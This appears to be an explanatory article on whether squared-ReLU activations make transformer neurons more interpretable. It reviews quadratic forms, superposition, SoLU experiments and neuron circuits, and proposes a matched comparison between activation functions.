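For a fixed set of active neurons, a squared-ReLU layer without biases is exactly quadratic. Each output coordinate equals xᵀMx, where M = Σ uᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ is a sum over the active neurons and uᵢ is neuron i's output weight for that coordinate. A plain-square layer has the same form, but its sum includes every neuron. The diagonal entries of M give the effect of each input coordinate by itself, and the other entries give the interactions between pairs. For the neuron with w = (1, 1) and u = 1 alone, every entry of M is 1.

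We can also find M's principal axes, which are perpendicular input directions whose effects add. In a layer with many active neurons, these axes usually mix several neurons, so individual neurons aren't the natural units of this analysis.

The cutoff limits this analysis because M changes whenever an input crosses a neuron's hyperplane. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the hyperplanes typically divide the input space into more than 10⁷⁰⁰ regions, each with its own set of active neurons. A bilinear layer, a gated layer without an activation function, avoids this problem. Its neurons compute (w·x)(v·x), so a single matrix M describes each output coordinate on every input. Researchers can analyse that matrix from the weights alone, whereas with squared ReLU they must first choose an input and find out which neurons are active.

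Sparsity makes a single input easier to analyze. If 10% of the 3,072 neurons are active on a token, only about 307 terms enter M. A ReLU layer is simpler still, because it is linear for a fixed set of active neurons, so its inputs don't interact. GELU and SwiGLU layers have no such exact form, because their activation functions aren't polynomials on any region.

A squared-ReLU neuron's output weights u are also easier to interpret than a SwiGLU neuron's, because a squared-ReLU activation is never negative, so the neuron can only push the output in the direction of u. ReLU neurons have the same advantage.

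Elhage and colleagues show that, in a one-layer transformer, multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the model's predictions reveals which tokens the neuron makes more likely. This ignores the effect of normalisation. One neuron was active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Its weights favoured tokens that randomly mix capital and small letters, and made common English words less likely.

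In deeper models, later layers process the neuron's contribution, so its output weights don't show its full effect. If features are spread over many neurons, understanding one neuron explains only a small part of each feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, say that interpretable features typically combine "extremely many neurons", each with its own nonlinearity. That makes it hard to trace a feature's effect through the layer even when every weight is known.

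### Superposition with plain squares

Scherlis and colleagues studied superposition in a small network that uses a plain square as its activation function, which makes the mathematics tractable. The network receives independent features x₁, x₂, …, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its target output is Σᵢvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features, and every neuron has an output weight of 1.

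Write Wᵢ for the list of feature i's weights in all the neurons, and κ for the kurtosis, which here is the average of xᵢ⁴. With the best output bias, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different features. The first term measures how badly the network represents each feature's own effect. The second comes from the product terms, which the network produces although the target contains none. Scherlis and colleagues call these "hallucinated correlations".

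With one neuron and two features of importance 1, the loss is κ − 1 if the neuron represents only one feature, with w = (1, 0). If it represents both equally with the best weights, the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Representing both gives a lower loss exactly when κ is greater than 3, which is also the threshold that Scherlis and colleagues derive for the general case.

Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are uniform over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is κ = 1.8/p. Superposition therefore gives a lower loss than a dedicated neuron when p is below 60%. With p = 20%, the dedicated neuron has a loss of 8 and the shared one a loss of 3.2. With p = 80%, the dedicated neuron is better, with a loss of 1.25 compared with about 1.54.

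This result shows that quadratic growth doesn't prevent superposition when features are rare, but not how often squared-ReLU neurons would be polysemantic. Because the plain-square neurons all have the same output weight, rotating them leaves the loss unchanged, so even features that don't overlap can be spread over several neurons. Squared ReLU's cutoff removes this freedom, which might or might not lead training to align neurons with features.

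Scherlis and colleagues also ran versions with ReLU and GELU, changing the activation function in both the network and the target, and found the same overall pattern. Common features either received a full dimension or were left out, while rare features could share dimensions.

### Softmax linear units

The best evidence that an activation function can make neurons more interpretable comes from softmax linear units (SoLU), which Elhage and colleagues designed for this purpose. SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight, computed over all the pre-activations in the layer, so large pre-activations suppress small ones. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

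SoLU and squared ReLU are both superlinear, meaning that their output grows more than proportionally as the pre-activation increases. *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that such functions amplify a feature concentrated in one neuron more than one spread over many, which could encourage training to align features with neurons.

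Squared ReLU has this effect too. Pre-activations of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. ReLU leaves these lengths unchanged, whereas squared ReLU gives a length of 4 for the concentrated version and 2 for the spread-out one. But SoLU's effect is stronger. Pre-activations of 4 and 1 have a ratio of 16 after squaring and about 80 after SoLU. Squared ReLU also doesn't make neurons suppress one another, as SoLU does.

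Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models and ordinary transformers with 1 to 64 layers. Evaluators judged 60 neurons per model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at texts that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. With 60 neurons in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

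SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm after the activation function fixed this but made the interpretability result harder to understand. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes all its activations small, and LayerNorm can then enlarge them. Features could therefore remain in small activations that the evaluators never saw. LayerNorm may also have contributed to the improvement in interpretability. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

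One of the researchers examined about 1,000 activations of a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. This supports the idea of hidden features, although the test was informal and not blinded. Bagiński and colleagues looked for the same effect in a one-layer SoLU model and found no compelling evidence of it. They did this work at a hackathon and warn that they didn't check the results carefully.

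Most squared-ReLU transformers have no normalisation directly after the activation function, so they lack this way of restoring small activations. Larger output weights can't replace it, because they scale a neuron's strong and weak activations by the same factor. The squared-ReLU models that Loshchilov and Ginsburg trained with the nGPT recipe are a possible exception, because it normalises the output of the whole feed-forward block for each token.

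Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, which reveal little about the weaker ones. The concern applies at least as much to squared ReLU. Squaring preserves the order of positive activations, so a neuron with fixed weights has the same strongest examples under ReLU and squared ReLU. Any difference in this test would have to come from differences in the trained weights.

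### Interpretable circuits without squared ReLU

Recent work suggests that neurons can be useful units of analysis even in gated models. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose gated layers resemble SwiGLU, on subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

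They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that preference and kept only the highest-ranked ones. To test the resulting circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with averages and measured how much of the preference remained. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of it. (They counted the same neuron at different positions in the sentence separately.)

These circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders because they expect individual neurons to be too polysemantic.

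With an earlier ranking method, circuits built from neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the layer's output. The output is just the activations multiplied by a matrix, so this gap supports the idea that the neuron basis is special.

However, the neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. A neuron that helps with verb agreement may also respond to something unrelated, and a test that uses only sentences that test agreement wouldn't reveal it. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats polysemantic neurons as a continuing problem and proposes a method for explaining them. Arora and colleagues' result shows that squared ReLU isn't necessary for small neuron circuits, but not whether it would make them smaller.

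Automated explanations, in which one language model describes what activates another model's neurons, also provide some evidence. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of these explanations, and the accompanying paper of the same name mentions a sparse activation function among its experiments. This supports the idea that the activation function matters, but sparsity is different from squaring because a sparse function need not be superlinear.

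### How a matched comparison could work

A direct test would be to train language models that differ only in their activation function, on the same data with the same number of parameters, and compare them at the same validation loss. ReLU and GELU are the simplest alternatives to compare with squared ReLU, because models of equal size have the same number of neurons with all three. A SwiGLU model of that size has a third fewer neurons per layer. Jermyn and colleagues found that networks with more neurons per layer were more monosemantic, so a comparison with SwiGLU would also need a SwiGLU model with as many neurons as the squared ReLU model.

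Each version would need several training runs, because two networks with the same loss can differ in how monosemantic they are, depending on the solution that training finds, as Jermyn and colleagues showed. Reliably detecting an increase from 35% to 45% in the share of interpretable neurons would also require judging about 370 neurons per group, compared with the 60 that Elhage and colleagues judged in each model.

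Automated scoring makes it practical to measure how well explanations fit individual neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides an open-source system for generating and evaluating explanations, with five new scoring techniques. The system was built for sparse autoencoders, but researchers could apply the same approach to neurons. They would need to test explanations on weak activations and on texts that don't activate the neuron, as well as on the strongest examples.

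Squared ReLU would get better interpretability scores on some measures even if training produced the same weights. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 5 on the 1% of tokens with feature A, 1 on another 10% with an unrelated feature B, and a negative pre-activation on the rest. If an explanation mentions only A, the correlation between its predictions and the neuron's activations is 0.85 for ReLU and 0.99 for squared ReLU, although the neuron responds to B equally often in both cases.

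Taking the square root of the squared-ReLU activations before scoring would remove this advantage, because the square root recovers max(0, z). If squared ReLU still scored higher than ReLU, that would mean training had produced neurons that match their explanations better. If the difference disappeared, the squaring itself would have caused it.
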